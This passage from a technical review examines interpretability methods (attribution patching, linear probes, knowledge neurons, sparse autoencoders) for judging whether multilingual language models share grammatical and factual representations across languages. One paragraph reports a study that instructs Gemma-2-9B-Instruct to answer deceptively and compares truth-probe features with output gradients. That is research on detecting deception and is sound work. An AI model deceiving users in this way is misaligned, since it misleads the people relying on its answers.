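Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, combined relevance propagation with minimal pairs. They keep the formula for attribution patching but replace the slope with a propagation coefficient $\rho$:

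$$\text{score}(a) = (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})\,\rho$$

To calculate $\rho$, they run an ordinary backward pass but treat some parts of the model as constants. For example, the activation function GELU multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. They fix this factor at its value in the current run, so the coefficient becomes output divided by input. A similar rule for the capped unit above gives a ratio of 1/4 at the value 4. Multiplying this by 3 gives $\rho = 0.75$, and the score is again −3, from a single backward pass.

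The rule gives the correct result here only because the singular value is zero. If it were 2, the lead would stay at 3 after patching. The true effect and the integrated-gradients score would both be 0, but the relevance score would be (2 − 4) × 0.75 = −1.5.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also treat attention weights, which set how much a head takes from each earlier word, as constants. This makes the scores more stable, but a unit that influences the verb only by changing which word a head attends to will get a score of zero.

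### Accuracy against exact patching

Nanda compared attribution patching with exact patching in GPT-2 Small, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which should continue with "Mary". Attribution patching gave good estimates for individual attention heads and most layer outputs, but poor ones for the first MLP and for the residual stream as a whole. The method uses a straight-line approximation, which works best for small changes, and replacing the entire residual stream is a large change. Nanda recommends using the method to generate hypotheses that researchers then test more rigorously.

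Kramár and colleagues ran a more systematic comparison on Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. One of the two reasons they found that attribution patching misses important units is saturated attention. When an attention head gives nearly all its weight to one word, small changes barely affect it, but the full patch may redirect it. They corrected this by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using gradients only for the rest of the model.

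The other reason is that a unit's direct and indirect effects can nearly cancel. Suppose a unit raises the metric by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, for a total effect of 1. If the approximation overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true effect. To catch such units, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass with each layer blocked in turn, then average the absolute values of the scores.

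Even without the corrections, attribution patching found the most important units with less compute than any alternative tested. Missed units are a more serious problem than false alarms, because a researcher can check the top-ranked units by exact patching but cannot check all the others. In a cross-lingual study, missing a unit in only one language would make the two languages look more separate than they are.

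Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested both methods in eight models, using 100 sentence pairs of the John-and-Mary type. Relevance propagation improved most on attribution patching in the residual stream and the MLP outputs. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with exact patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for relevance propagation. Kramár and colleagues had good results with attribution patching, but they scored single neurons and parts of attention heads. This test scored the entire output of an MLP, the kind of large component for which Nanda had also found poor estimates. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also looked for the sparse features behind subject–verb agreement in a small Pythia model, where relevance propagation did about as well as integrated gradients with less computation.

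A good ranking of single units doesn't guarantee that the top units are enough to produce the behaviour together. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, test this directly. They keep a method's top-ranked components, together called a circuit, and replace all the others with their values from a contrasting input. Faithfulness is the share of the model's behaviour that survives:

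$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing kept})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{nothing kept})}$$

If the full model favours the right answer by 3, the model with everything replaced favours the wrong one by 3, and the circuit favours the right one by 1.5, then $f$ is 4.5/6 = 0.75. Mueller and colleagues measured $f$ at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. Across tasks such as arithmetic and multiple-choice science questions, the best methods were attribution and mask optimisation, which trains a mask to select the components to keep.

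*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* tried relevance propagation on the same benchmark. In the 2026 paper, the benchmark's two best attribution methods can take the gradient on different sentences, which matters when comparing methods. The simpler method uses the original input, while the one based on integrated gradients uses the contrasting input when it takes a single step. In the capped example, the estimate is either 0 or 12, depending on which input is used.

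Attribution's accuracy in one model is also a poor guide to its accuracy in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares attribution with exact patching in two models that control robots from images and written instructions. The correlation between the two methods across layers was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7. In π0.5 it was 0.097, even after the researchers excluded instruction changes that involved directions.

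The comparisons in language models used English prompts, so they don't show whether the estimates are equally good in other languages. Researchers running a multilingual study can check this by patching a sample of units exactly in each language and comparing the results with the estimates.

### Which words matter in each language

Early cross-lingual work applied attribution to input tokens. In *Do Multi-Lingual Pre-trained Language Models Reveal Consistent Token Attributions in Different Languages?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained multilingual BERT and similar models on English examples of three tasks, including deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They then used integrated gradients to score the words of parallel sentences, starting the path from a text in which padding replaced every word.

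To compare two sentences, they scaled the scores in each to add up to 1 and looked for the best way of matching the importance of English words to that of the translation's words:

$$C = \max_f \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}\,\mathrm{sim}(s_i, t_j)$$

$f_{ij}$ is the amount of importance matched between English word $s_i$ and foreign word $t_j$, and $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity of their vectors in a common space. Most results were below 0.5. For deciding whether one sentence follows from another, results ranged from about 0.19 for Arabic to 0.35 for Spanish and Chinese. The researchers concluded that the models give different importance to words with the same meaning.

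The scores are weak evidence for this. If each French word had the same importance as its English counterpart, but the vectors of translated words had a similarity of only 0.4, $C$ would be about 0.4. English compared with itself scores 1 because every word matches itself perfectly. On the same task, the five models' scores for each language are also within about 0.02 of each other, while the differences between languages are much larger. We would expect this if $C$ mostly measured how well the word vectors of two languages align. Better alignment could also explain why languages with higher scores did better on the tasks.

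A more basic question is whether the scores identify important words at all. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tests this by keeping the 20% of tokens with the highest scores, removing or replacing the rest, and measuring how much of the original prediction remains. It then repeats the test with 50 random sets of the same number of tokens. The win rate is the percentage of random sets that preserve less of the prediction than the highest-scoring tokens do, so a useless method should score about 50%.

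They tested seven models with up to 8 billion parameters, scoring tokens with either gradients or attention weights. In English, 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and scoring method did worse than random when the researchers deleted the remaining tokens. Most of these used gradients, which often gave the highest scores to function words at the start of the sentence, such as "a", rather than to words like "gorgeous" in a film review.

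Basu and Chakraborty then tested the scoring methods on classifying texts as positive or negative in French, German, Hindi, Chinese, Turkish and Arabic. When they deleted the other tokens, the win rate of attention in French was 80.8% for Llama 3.1 but 15.8% for GPT-2. Neither scoring method was consistently better. In Arabic, Mistral's win rate was 72.6% with attention and 39.9% with gradients, while in French LFM2 did better with gradients. Win rates also depended on how the researchers removed tokens. For Llama 3.1 with attention in Arabic, the win rate fell from 63.4% to 44.8% when they replaced the other tokens with tokens from other texts instead of deleting them.

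The texts in each language came from different sources, so the differences in score may not mean that attention explains some languages better than others. When Basu and Chakraborty used English reviews translated into French, GPT-2 scored 37.6% instead of 15.8%. Another table in the paper, which varies the share of tokens kept, lists 49.0% for GPT-2 in French with the same 20% of tokens. The researchers decline to rank the languages, which seems right given how much these scores vary. They also note that they tested the model's behaviour, not its internal representations.

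### Knowledge neurons

The best-known claim that attribution has found language-independent units comes from Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*. They gave multilingual BERT and mGPT, a model that predicts the next word, factual prompts such as "The capital of Tanzania is" in English and Chinese. They then used integrated gradients to score each neuron's contribution to the probability of the correct answer. A neuron that scored above a threshold was a knowledge neuron for that fact and language, and it was language-independent if it passed in both languages. The language-independent neurons were mostly in the last one or two layers.

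To test the neurons, Chen and colleagues suppressed or enhanced them and compared the change in the probability of the fact with the change for an unrelated fact. They added the ratios for suppression and enhancement, so edits that affected both facts equally would score 2.

| Facts tested in | Neurons edited | Multilingual BERT | mGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Shared by both languages | 2.36 | 2.54 |
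| English | From the other language | 2.14 | 2.40 |
| English | From both languages in turn | 3.80 | 4.29 |
| Chinese | Shared by both languages | 7.18 | 8.87 |
| Chinese | From the other language | 2.29 | 2.35 |
| Chinese | From both languages in turn | 4.09 | 3.65 |

Editing the shared neurons worked very well on Chinese facts. On English facts, it was barely more selective than an edit that changes everything equally, and editing the two languages' neurons one after the other worked much better. If the shared neurons stored a fact independently of language, we would expect editing them to work well in both languages. Editing neurons found in one language also had almost no selective effect on facts in the other.

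Another problem is that a neuron can get a high score for contributing to any of the things a model has to represent to complete a prompt, as Guerin, Nefdt and Chemla (2025) point out in *Qualifying Knowledge and Knowledge Sharing in Multilingual Models*. For "The capital of France is", these are France and Paris, the relation "capital of", and the structure and language of the prompt. In BERT, OPT, Llama and Gemma models, Guerin and colleagues found that some knowledge neurons encode particular entities, but others have a less transparent role and respond to several unrelated things.

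The control used by Chen and colleagues would not separate these cases. Their unrelated fact was of a different type, so a neuron that represented "capital of" in general could raise the probability of Dodoma without affecting a fact about someone's profession, and be mistaken for the place where the model stores Tanzania's capital. A prompt about another country's capital would be a better control, because it would keep the relation and the wording the same.

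Guerin and colleagues found a large overlap between the knowledge neurons for different languages, with some shared by all ten languages they tested. They interpret this as a sign of a partly language-independent system for retrieving facts. Their results support the existence of shared units but cast doubt on the claim that each one stores a particular fact.

*One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024) later refined the method by adding an estimate of uncertainty to integrated gradients, to locate the shared neurons more accurately. It also checks the result by manipulating those neurons. *MEMLA* (2024) applies the method to editing facts, starting from the intersection across languages and editing shared and language-specific neurons separately.

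### Different output words in each language

In a cross-lingual comparison, the target metric itself changes with the language: where the English one compares "are" with "is", the French one compares "sont" with "est". The model calculates each logit by multiplying the final activation $h$ by a vector $u$ that belongs to the word, so leaving aside the final normalisation, the slopes at the end of the model are

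$$\frac{\partial m_{\text{en}}}{\partial h} = u_{\text{are}} - u_{\text{is}}, \qquad \frac{\partial m_{\text{fr}}}{\partial h} = u_{\text{sont}} - u_{\text{est}}$$

Every score comes from passing one of these two vectors backwards through the model. In the last layers, a neuron that specifically promotes "sont" will rank high in French and low in English, even if both languages used the same representation of plural until then. Low overlap between the top units in late layers is therefore partly due to the different output words. Earlier units can have similar scores in both languages if later layers convert a shared signal into the right verb for each language.

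Mueller and colleagues note that the metric, like the contrasting input, "defines the task". If the metric were the probability of "sont" alone, a unit that makes the model write French would score well, because it makes French words in general more likely. Using the logit of "sont" minus the logit of "est" largely cancels this effect. Nanda gives the same reason for using logit differences, which cancel the effect of units that only make a certain kind of word more likely.

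Using probabilities also makes scores hard to compare across languages. The slope of a word's probability $p$ with respect to its own logit is $p(1-p)$. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99 in English and 0.6 in Chinese, the slopes are about 0.01 and 0.24. A neuron that raises the correct word's logit by the same amount in both languages would get a plain-gradient score about 24 times higher in Chinese. Chen and colleagues allow for such differences by setting each language's threshold relative to its highest score.

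Logit differences also have a weakness, as Kramár and colleagues point out, because they depend on the choice of incorrect word, which may mean little when several continuations are plausible. They also can't distinguish two words at the first token if that token is the same, as when a model splits "marche" and "marchent", the French singular and plural forms of "walk", into pieces that both begin with "march".

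A researcher can estimate how much the choice of words affects the overlap by comparing different words within one language. Suppose the top 100 units for "is" and "are" share 60 with the top 100 for "walks" and "walk". An overlap of 55 between English and French would then be close to the overlap between two English verbs, which would suggest that the languages share most of the units that do not depend on a particular verb. If the two English verbs shared 95 units, an overlap of 55 between the languages would point to a real difference between them.

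## When probe and attribution scores must agree and when they need not

Probing and attribution can give different answers about whether English and French share the concept "plural" in a model without either being wrong, because they use different information about the model. Writing both methods in the same notation shows how little of that information overlaps.

### One notation for both methods

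A unit here is one number in the activation at a given layer and token position. Let $\delta$ be the mean activation for plural sentences minus the mean for singular ones, so $\delta_i$ is the average change in unit $i$. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance within each class, which measures how much each unit varies, and how units vary together, among sentences with the same label. Let $g$ be the gradient of the target metric with respect to the activation, so $g_i$ is the metric's slope for unit $i$. Each language has its own $\delta$, $\Sigma$ and $g$.

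If the activations in both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance, the most accurate linear probe has the weights

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

and logistic regression approaches the same direction when it has enough data. For uncorrelated units, the formula just divides each $\delta_i$ by that unit's variance. A simpler probe uses $\delta$ itself as its weights and puts the threshold halfway between the mean scores of the two classes, as one of the three methods in *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) does.

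Attribution patching gives unit $i$ an average score of

$$g_i\,\delta_i$$

for a change from singular to plural, provided that the slope is roughly the same in every sentence. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the two factors as separate requirements. A neuron has to respond differently to "key" and "keys", and the model's prediction has to be sensitive to that difference.

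A probe is trained only on activations and labels, so it does not depend on $g$. Attribution uses $g$ but not $\Sigma$. Only $\delta$ appears in both formulas.

The notation also predicts probe transfer. Assume that the two languages have the same mean activation, that half the examples are plural, and that the threshold is at the midpoint. An English probe's accuracy in French is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w_{\text{en}} \cdot \delta_{\text{fr}}}{2\sqrt{w_{\text{en}}^{\top}\,\Sigma_{\text{fr}}\,w_{\text{en}}}}\right)$$

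where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The numerator is the distance between the mean scores of French plurals and French singulars, and the square root is the standard deviation of the scores within a class.

The next two models are hypothetical. In both, $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix, so every unit has variance 1 and no two units are correlated.

### A probe that transfers without common units

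The first model is a numerical version of the earlier example in which no later layer reads the unit that English and French share:

$$\delta_{\text{en}} = (2, 2, 0), \quad \delta_{\text{fr}} = (2, 0, 2), \quad g_{\text{en}} = (0, 1, 0), \quad g_{\text{fr}} = (0, 0, 1)$$

Unit 1 is the shared unit, unit 2 controls the English verb and unit 3 the French one.

The English probe has weights (2, 2, 0). On English sentences, the mean scores of plurals and singulars are 2×2 + 2×2 = 8 apart, so each is 4 from the threshold. The standard deviation is √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.83, so the threshold is 1.41 standard deviations from each mean and the accuracy is 92%. On French sentences, the means are only 2×2 = 4 apart, so the threshold is 0.71 standard deviations from each mean and the accuracy is 76%.

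The attribution scores are (0, 2, 0) in English and (0, 0, 2) in French, so the top units do not overlap. A researcher would report a partly shared representation after running only the probe, but two separate mechanisms after running only attribution.

### Common units without probe transfer

The second model has two units:

$$\delta_{\text{en}} = (1, 4), \quad \delta_{\text{fr}} = (1, -4), \quad g_{\text{en}} = g_{\text{fr}} = (1, 0)$$

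Here unit 1 controls the verb in both languages. Unit 2 is a much clearer marker of number, with opposite signs in the two languages, but it has no effect on the output.

The English probe has the weights (1, 4) and relies mostly on unit 2. In English the class means differ by 1 + 16 = 17, the standard deviation is √17 ≈ 4.12, and the accuracy is 98%. In French the difference is 1 − 16 = −15, so plurals score lower than singulars on average and the accuracy falls to 3%. Attribution gives (1, 0) in both languages, so it selects unit 1 in both.

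A researcher who saw an accuracy of 3% would at least notice that the sign was reversed. But if unit 2 did not respond to number in French, so that $\delta_{\text{fr}}$ was (1, 0), the probe's accuracy would be 55%. That would look like no sharing, even though both languages would still control the verb through unit 1 in exactly the same way.

### What each kind of sharing predicts

With uncorrelated units, the methods must agree in two extreme cases. If the languages have the same $\delta$, $\Sigma$ and $g$, the probe is equally accurate in both and the attribution scores are identical. If no unit distinguishes plural from singular in both languages, the English probe puts weight only on units that are uninformative in French, so it scores 50% on French. No unit can then have a non-zero attribution score in both languages. Between these extremes, the results can vary separately because $\delta$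 does not constrain $g$.

A third test is to add the English $\delta$ to French activations. This changes the French target metric by about $g_{\text{fr}} \cdot \delta_{\text{en}}$, which is 0 in the first imaginary model and 1 in the second, the same as in English.

| What the languages share | English probe on French | Top attributed units | Adding English δ in French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding and use (same δ, Σ and g) | As accurate as on English | The same | Same effect as in English |
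| Encoding only (same δ and Σ) | As accurate as on English | May not overlap | May have no effect |
| Use only (same g) | Any accuracy | May not overlap | Same effect as in English |
| Neither (separate, uncorrelated units, each affecting one language) | 50% | No overlap | No effect |

The claim that a readout transfers across languages is therefore about $\delta$ and $\Sigma$, and the claim that languages have common units is about the products $g_i\delta_i$. The claim that a concept has a common causal role is about $g$, at least in the directions that the researcher tests. Inferring from results which row of the table applies is less reliable, because a displaced language mean can make a probe fail and a poor gradient estimate can hide a common unit.

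In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) applied the test in the last column to negation. They found that $\delta$ from English sentences could add or remove negation when six models translated from Vietnamese, French and Chinese. This is evidence of a common causal role, but a probe could still transfer badly.

Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, measured probe transfer and steering across 17 languages in XGLM-1.7B, a multilingual next-word model. The probes were trained to distinguish sentences with correct subject–verb agreement from sentences with an agreement error. The Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic probes did no better than guessing, even in their own languages. Yet when Rahbar added each language's probe direction to the model as it processed the other languages, all 17 directions strengthened its preference for the grammatical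 sentence more than random directions of the same size did.

Steering with a probe's weights depends on $g \cdot w$, while classification depends on how far apart the classes are relative to the noise, so a weight vector can be too noisy to classify well and still push the output in the right direction. Rahbar found that probe transfer declined with syntactic distance between languages (correlation −0.66), while the advantage of steering showed no reliable trend. But the probes were less accurate in the more distant languages, so Rahbar could not tell whether transfer declined because of weaker probes or because those languages share less.

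### Why a large probe weight does not locate a concept

When units are correlated, the probe's weights don't show which of them encode the concept. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explained this for classifiers trained on brain recordings, whose measurement channels correspond to units. Suppose channel 1 records a signal of interest plus the heartbeat, and channel 2 records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts channel 2 from channel 1, so its weights are 1 and −1. They are equally large, although channel 2 contains none of the signal of interest.

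Another of their examples has two classes with

$$\delta = (3, 0), \qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1.02 & -0.30 \\ -0.30 & 0.15 \end{pmatrix}$$

Only channel 1 differs between the classes, but $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ is proportional to (1, 2), so channel 2 gets twice the weight of channel 1. Using channel 2 to cancel noise raises the classifier's accuracy from about 93% with channel 1 alone to 99%.

Suppose the numbers above describe English, and French has the same $\Sigma$ but $\delta = (0, 3)$, so that only channel 2 encodes the concept in French. The English probe would classify French almost perfectly, better than it classifies English, even though no channel encodes the concept in both languages. If the channels were uncorrelated, it would score 50% on French. Attribution avoids this problem because a unit with $\delta_i = 0$ gets an average score of zero whatever its slope.

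Stańczak and colleagues selected neurons by how much they improve a probe, but this method can also select neurons that cancel noise. In the example, it would choose channel 1 first and then channel 2, because channel 2 makes the predictions more accurate. Some of the neurons that two languages share could therefore be ones that cancel the same noise.

Haufe and colleagues also derived a correction. Multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the data gives the activation pattern, which shows how strongly each channel reflects what the classifier extracts. If the weights are $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, the pattern points along $\delta$. In simulations with 64 channels, the weights of an ordinary logistic regression correlated at 0.44 with the true pattern. Penalising large weights raised this to 0.76, and the corrected patterns reached at least 0.96.

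Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied the same penalty, known as ridge regression, in language models. They worked with principal components, which are directions along which the activations vary without being correlated. For each component the probe's weight is

$$w = \frac{\text{covariance with the target}}{\text{variance} + \lambda/n}$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty and $n$ the number of examples. With no penalty, a component that hardly varies can get a huge weight from a slight chance correlation. As $\lambda$ grows, the weights become proportional to the covariance, which for a two-valued concept means that they turn from $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ towards $\delta$.

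Emneby and colleagues tested this on people's birth years in Llama-2-7B. The probe without a penalty predicted the years in its training data best. But when they replaced the part of the activation along its direction with the value from another person, the error in producing the other person's decade of birth was 13.7, the same as with no replacement. With a ridge probe it was 7.1, close to the 6.4 for a direction trained to make the replacement work. They chose the ridge penalty by this same test, so the result shows that a suitable penalty exists, but not that choosing one for predictive accuracy would find it.

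Two methods can be equally accurate and still find different directions. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) classifies the failures of medical language models into three types. Its probe weights and differences of means pointed in different directions but got 51.2% and 51.5% of cases right. Because accuracy is a poor guide to direction, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* builds its steering directions from class means.

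### Attribution applied to a probe

Some researchers use the probe's own logit as the target metric. The slope of $w \cdot h + b$ with respect to the activation is $w$, so $g = w$ and the score of unit $i$ becomes $w_i\delta_i$. These scores add up to

$$\sum_i w_i\,\delta_i = \delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

which is the distance between the mean scores of the two classes. Attribution then divides the probe's ability to separate the classes among the units. It is more informative than the raw weights, since the noise-cancelling channel in the example from brain recordings would get a score of zero. But it contains no information about what the model does with the concept, so it cannot serve as independent confirmation of the probe.

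Ranking units by probe score can even select the wrong unit in both languages. In the second imaginary model, the English probe has weights (1, 4) and the French probe has weights (1, −4). Multiplying each probe's weights by the $\delta$ for its language gives (1, 16) in both cases, because the two minus signs in French cancel. Unit 2 therefore ranks first in both languages, although it has no effect on the output and its sign reverses between them. Attribution to the verb would have selected unit 1.

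Brinkmann and colleagues scored sparse features in this way, with a separate probe for each concept and language. When they removed the features that ranked highly in at least two languages, the performance of the Llama 3 probes fell to 61%. Removing only the most multilingual quarter of these features lowered it almost as much, to 64%. This shows that the probes depend on a fairly small set of multilingual features, but not that the model does, because the researchers selected the features by their effect on the probes and measured the damage on the same probes. They tested the model separately in translation experiments, where they changed the features and examined the text it produced. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) also attributes a probe's output to parts of the model, so it has the same limit.

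Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) estimated how far a probe's weights and the output gradient can diverge in a real model in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively when asked whether statements were true. They ranked the same sparse features by their alignment with a truth probe and by the slope of the model's "True" logit minus its "False" logit. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features. This is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance, but the full rankings were only weakly correlated (0.10).

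Neither ranking accounts for how much a feature's activation changes, so strictly the comparison is between $w$ and $g$, not between a probe and attribution patching. Removing the 16 features most aligned with the probe changed 6.1% of the model's answers, while removing 16 that Tiwari and colleagues chose by combining alignment with activation changed 17.6%. Attribution to a probe may therefore be better than the probe's weights at finding features that affect the output, although the evidence is for one concept and one model.

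## Sparse features and the counting of overlap

The number of neurons two languages share is hard to interpret if each neuron responds to several unrelated things. Brinkmann and colleagues cite a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Such a neuron could rank high in English for one reason and in Korean for another. A researcher would then count it as shared, although it represents no single concept common to both languages. Many researchers therefore count sparse features instead.

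### How a sparse autoencoder decomposes an activation

A neuron mixes concepts when the directions that represent them do not line up with single neurons. Take a model with two neurons, in which plural lies along (0.6, 0.8) and past tense along (0.8, −0.6). The Spanish verb "hablaron" ("they spoke") is both plural and past. If it has the value 2 along each direction, its activation is

$$2\,(0.6,\ 0.8) + 2\,(0.8,\ -0.6) = (2.8,\ 0.4)$$

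The first neuron's activation is high because both concepts raise it. The second neuron's activation is close to zero because the concepts push it in opposite directions, so a researcher who looked only at that neuron would see almost no sign of either concept.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns directions like these from a large sample of activations. It writes each activation $x$ as

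$$x = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + \varepsilon(x)$$

where $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, with length 1, and $f_i(x)$ is how active that feature is, which is never negative. The vector $b$ is constant, and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the part of the activation that the features fail to reconstruct. For "hablaron", an ideal autoencoder would give the plural feature and the past-tense feature the value 2 and all other features the value 0.

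Nobody tells the autoencoder which concepts to look for. It computes each $f_i$ from the activation with one layer of learned weights and replaces negative results with zero. In the standard design, training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. The first term rewards accuracy, and the second is a penalty that keeps most features at zero. The penalty also makes the active features too small. If one feature should have the value 2, training minimises $(2 - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which gives $f = 2 - \lambda/2$, or 1.8 when $\lambda$ is 0.4. Brinkmann and colleagues used a later design, the gated autoencoder, which avoids this by deciding separately whether a feature is active and how strongly.

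The set of features is called a dictionary, and it usually has many more features than the activation has numbers. An activation in Llama-3-8B has 4,096 numbers, and Brinkmann and colleagues trained 32,768 features, eight times as many.

### Grammatical concepts in 23 languages

Brinkmann and colleagues compared Llama-3-8B, trained on text that was over 90% English, with Aya-23-8B, built for 23 languages. They took sentences in those 23 languages from Universal Dependencies and kept the grammatical concepts that were annotated in at least six of the languages. For each sentence, they summed the activations of all tokens at layer 16, the middle of the model. They then trained a separate logistic regression probe for each concept in each language.

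The researchers next looked for the sparse features behind each probe. They scored every feature by attribution patching, with the probe's logit as the target metric, using integrated gradients with ten points on the path. A small fraction of the features accounted for most of the effect, so they kept the 32 highest-scoring features for each probe and compared these lists between languages.

The overlap reached 50% for some concepts. Feature 22860 was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. Concepts that more languages express, such as grammatical number, tended to have more overlap, and most concepts had several features that nearly all the relevant languages shared. Llama and Aya had similar results except on a few concepts, including negation, on which studies using other methods also conflict. A model trained mostly on English can therefore have as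 much overlap as one trained specifically for many languages.

The removal experiments in the previous section used these lists. With the multilingual features removed (those in the top 32 for at least two languages), the Llama probes averaged 61%, which the researchers describe as near chance. The average was only three points higher when just the most multilingual quarter was removed.

Brinkmann and colleagues ranked the features by how many languages they influenced and by the average size of their effect. The quarter they removed may therefore have mattered so much because its features were strong, not because they were multilingual. Removing an equally strong set of features that each influence only one language would distinguish between these explanations, if enough such features exist.

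### Steering translations

As the previous section showed, these experiments explain the probes, not what the model does with a concept. But the study's project page, *Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts Across Typologically Diverse Languages* (2025), describes the result of the removal as a drop in "the model's ability to correctly predict grammatical properties". To find out whether the features affect the model's own output, the researchers had to change them while the model was generating text.

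They did this with translation between English, French, German and Turkish. For each concept, they read the texts that activated the multilingual features and picked the feature that was easiest to interpret. While Llama-3-8B translated a sentence, they set this feature to a multiple of the highest value it had reached on 20 million tokens of multilingual web text. They left the error term $\varepsilon(x)$ unchanged and set the feature only at the last token position of each step. If the feature represents past tense, a present-tense sentence should be translated into the past tense.

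To score each edit, they ran the finished translation through the model without intervening and checked whether the probe's label had changed. They tested 64 sentences in each setting. Changing a single feature often changed the translation's tense, number or gender, but for some concepts it often failed. The labels for other concepts rarely changed, so the edits were fairly selective. This also makes it less likely that the labels changed because the translations were garbled, since garbled text would probably affect several probes at once.

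The steering results are evidence of a common causal role, because a single feature could change the output in more than one language. They are weaker evidence of how the model normally uses the feature, because the researchers often had to push it well beyond its natural range, which sometimes produced nonsense such as endless repetition. On more varied sentences, they also had to tune the steering strength for each concept and language. Since they chose the strengths that worked best, the success rates are probably close to the highest this method can achieve.

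### What an overlap of 50% means

Brinkmann and colleagues measure overlap as intersection over union, the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If two lists of length $k$ have $c$ features in common, this is

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{c}{2k - c}$$

For $k = 32$, an intersection over union of 50% means that two lists share about 21 features, or two thirds of each list, because 21/(64 − 21) is 0.49. Other studies report the shared fraction of each list instead, which gives a higher number for the same result. Stańczak and colleagues found that lists of 50 neurons shared 20%, or 10 neurons, which is an intersection over union of only 11%.

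Two lists can also share features by chance. If each list is a random selection of $k$ features from the same pool of $N$, the expected number they share is $k^2/N$. With $k = 32$ and the full dictionary of 32,768 features, this is 1,024/32,768, or about 0.03.

That figure is too low as a baseline, because most features in the dictionary were never candidates. A feature that is inactive in all the test sentences has a score of zero and cannot enter the top 32. If only 500 features were active, random lists would have about two in common:

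| Length of each list | Features in the pool | Expected in common | Approximate IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 32,768 | 0.03 | 0.05% |
| 32 | 500 | 2 | 3% |
| 100 | 500 | 20 | 11% |
| 400 | 500 | 320 | 67% |

An overlap of 21 is far above chance for either pool. Random lists would share that many features on average only if the pool had about 49. Chance is an even less plausible explanation for feature 22860. If only 100 features were active, the expected number in the top 32 for all 15 languages by chance would be about four in a million.

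Random selection is still a weak comparison, because some features might rank high for almost any probe. Summing activations over all tokens tends to give long sentences larger totals, and long sentences are more likely to contain a plural noun, a past-tense verb or most other things a probe might look for. A feature that tracks sentence length could therefore help the probes for many concepts in every language.

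Brinkmann and colleagues provide a better baseline by comparing different concepts, such as masculine gender and singular number. On average, the sets of multilingual features for two concepts overlapped by 13.9%, with a standard deviation of 10.7 points. For two lists of 32, an intersection over union of 13.9% would mean about 8 shared features, four times as many as expected by chance from a pool of 500. Some pairs overlapped much more. Masculine and singular overlapped by 40.6%, which the researchers attribute to words that express both, such as French "il" ("he").

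The highest overlap between languages, 50%, is well above the mean of 13.9% for different concepts, so features that help with every concept cannot explain it. But an overlap of 20% between languages for some concept would be within the normal range for two different concepts. The researchers also calculated the 13.9% from sets they had pooled across languages. A closer baseline would compare English plural with French past tense, so that it differed from the real comparison only in the concept.

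### The length of the list and the order within it

The result also depends on $k$. Suppose that the same 10 features, and no others, affect the plural probe in each language. Lists of 10 would overlap completely. Lists of 32 would each include 22 more features with tiny scores, and if none of these matched, the overlap would be only 10/54, or 19%. Much longer lists can instead overstate the overlap, as the last row of the table shows. Researchers can avoid relying on one value of $k$ by plotting the overlap for many values next to the overlap expected by chance.

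Intersection over union also ignores the order of the features, so the strongest feature in English counts as shared even if it ranks 32nd in French. A rank correlation uses the whole order, and is 1 if both languages rank the features identically and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. But it gives differences among features that hardly matter the same weight as differences among the strongest ones. If 500 features are active and both languages have the same top 32, but the order is otherwise random, the rank correlation is only about 0.18.

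Including inactive features, by contrast, makes the rank correlation misleadingly high. Suppose the same 500 features are active in both languages with unrelated scores, and the remaining 32,268 score zero in both. The correlation across the whole dictionary would be above 0.99 because the same features are inactive in both languages. A rank correlation is therefore informative only if the researcher restricts it to active features, and it works best alongside the overlap among the top-ranked features.

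Some studies count the features that are active in a text without examining what those features contribute to. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. In one experiment, they compared the features active in translations of the same text and presented the overlap as evidence of a conceptual space that languages share.

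When Jermyn and Gurnee revisited these results, they found that the overlap increased with text length. They suggest that the model may need some context to build its representation. Alternatively, the score may mostly reflect spurious activity or features unrelated to meaning, such as those for position in the text.

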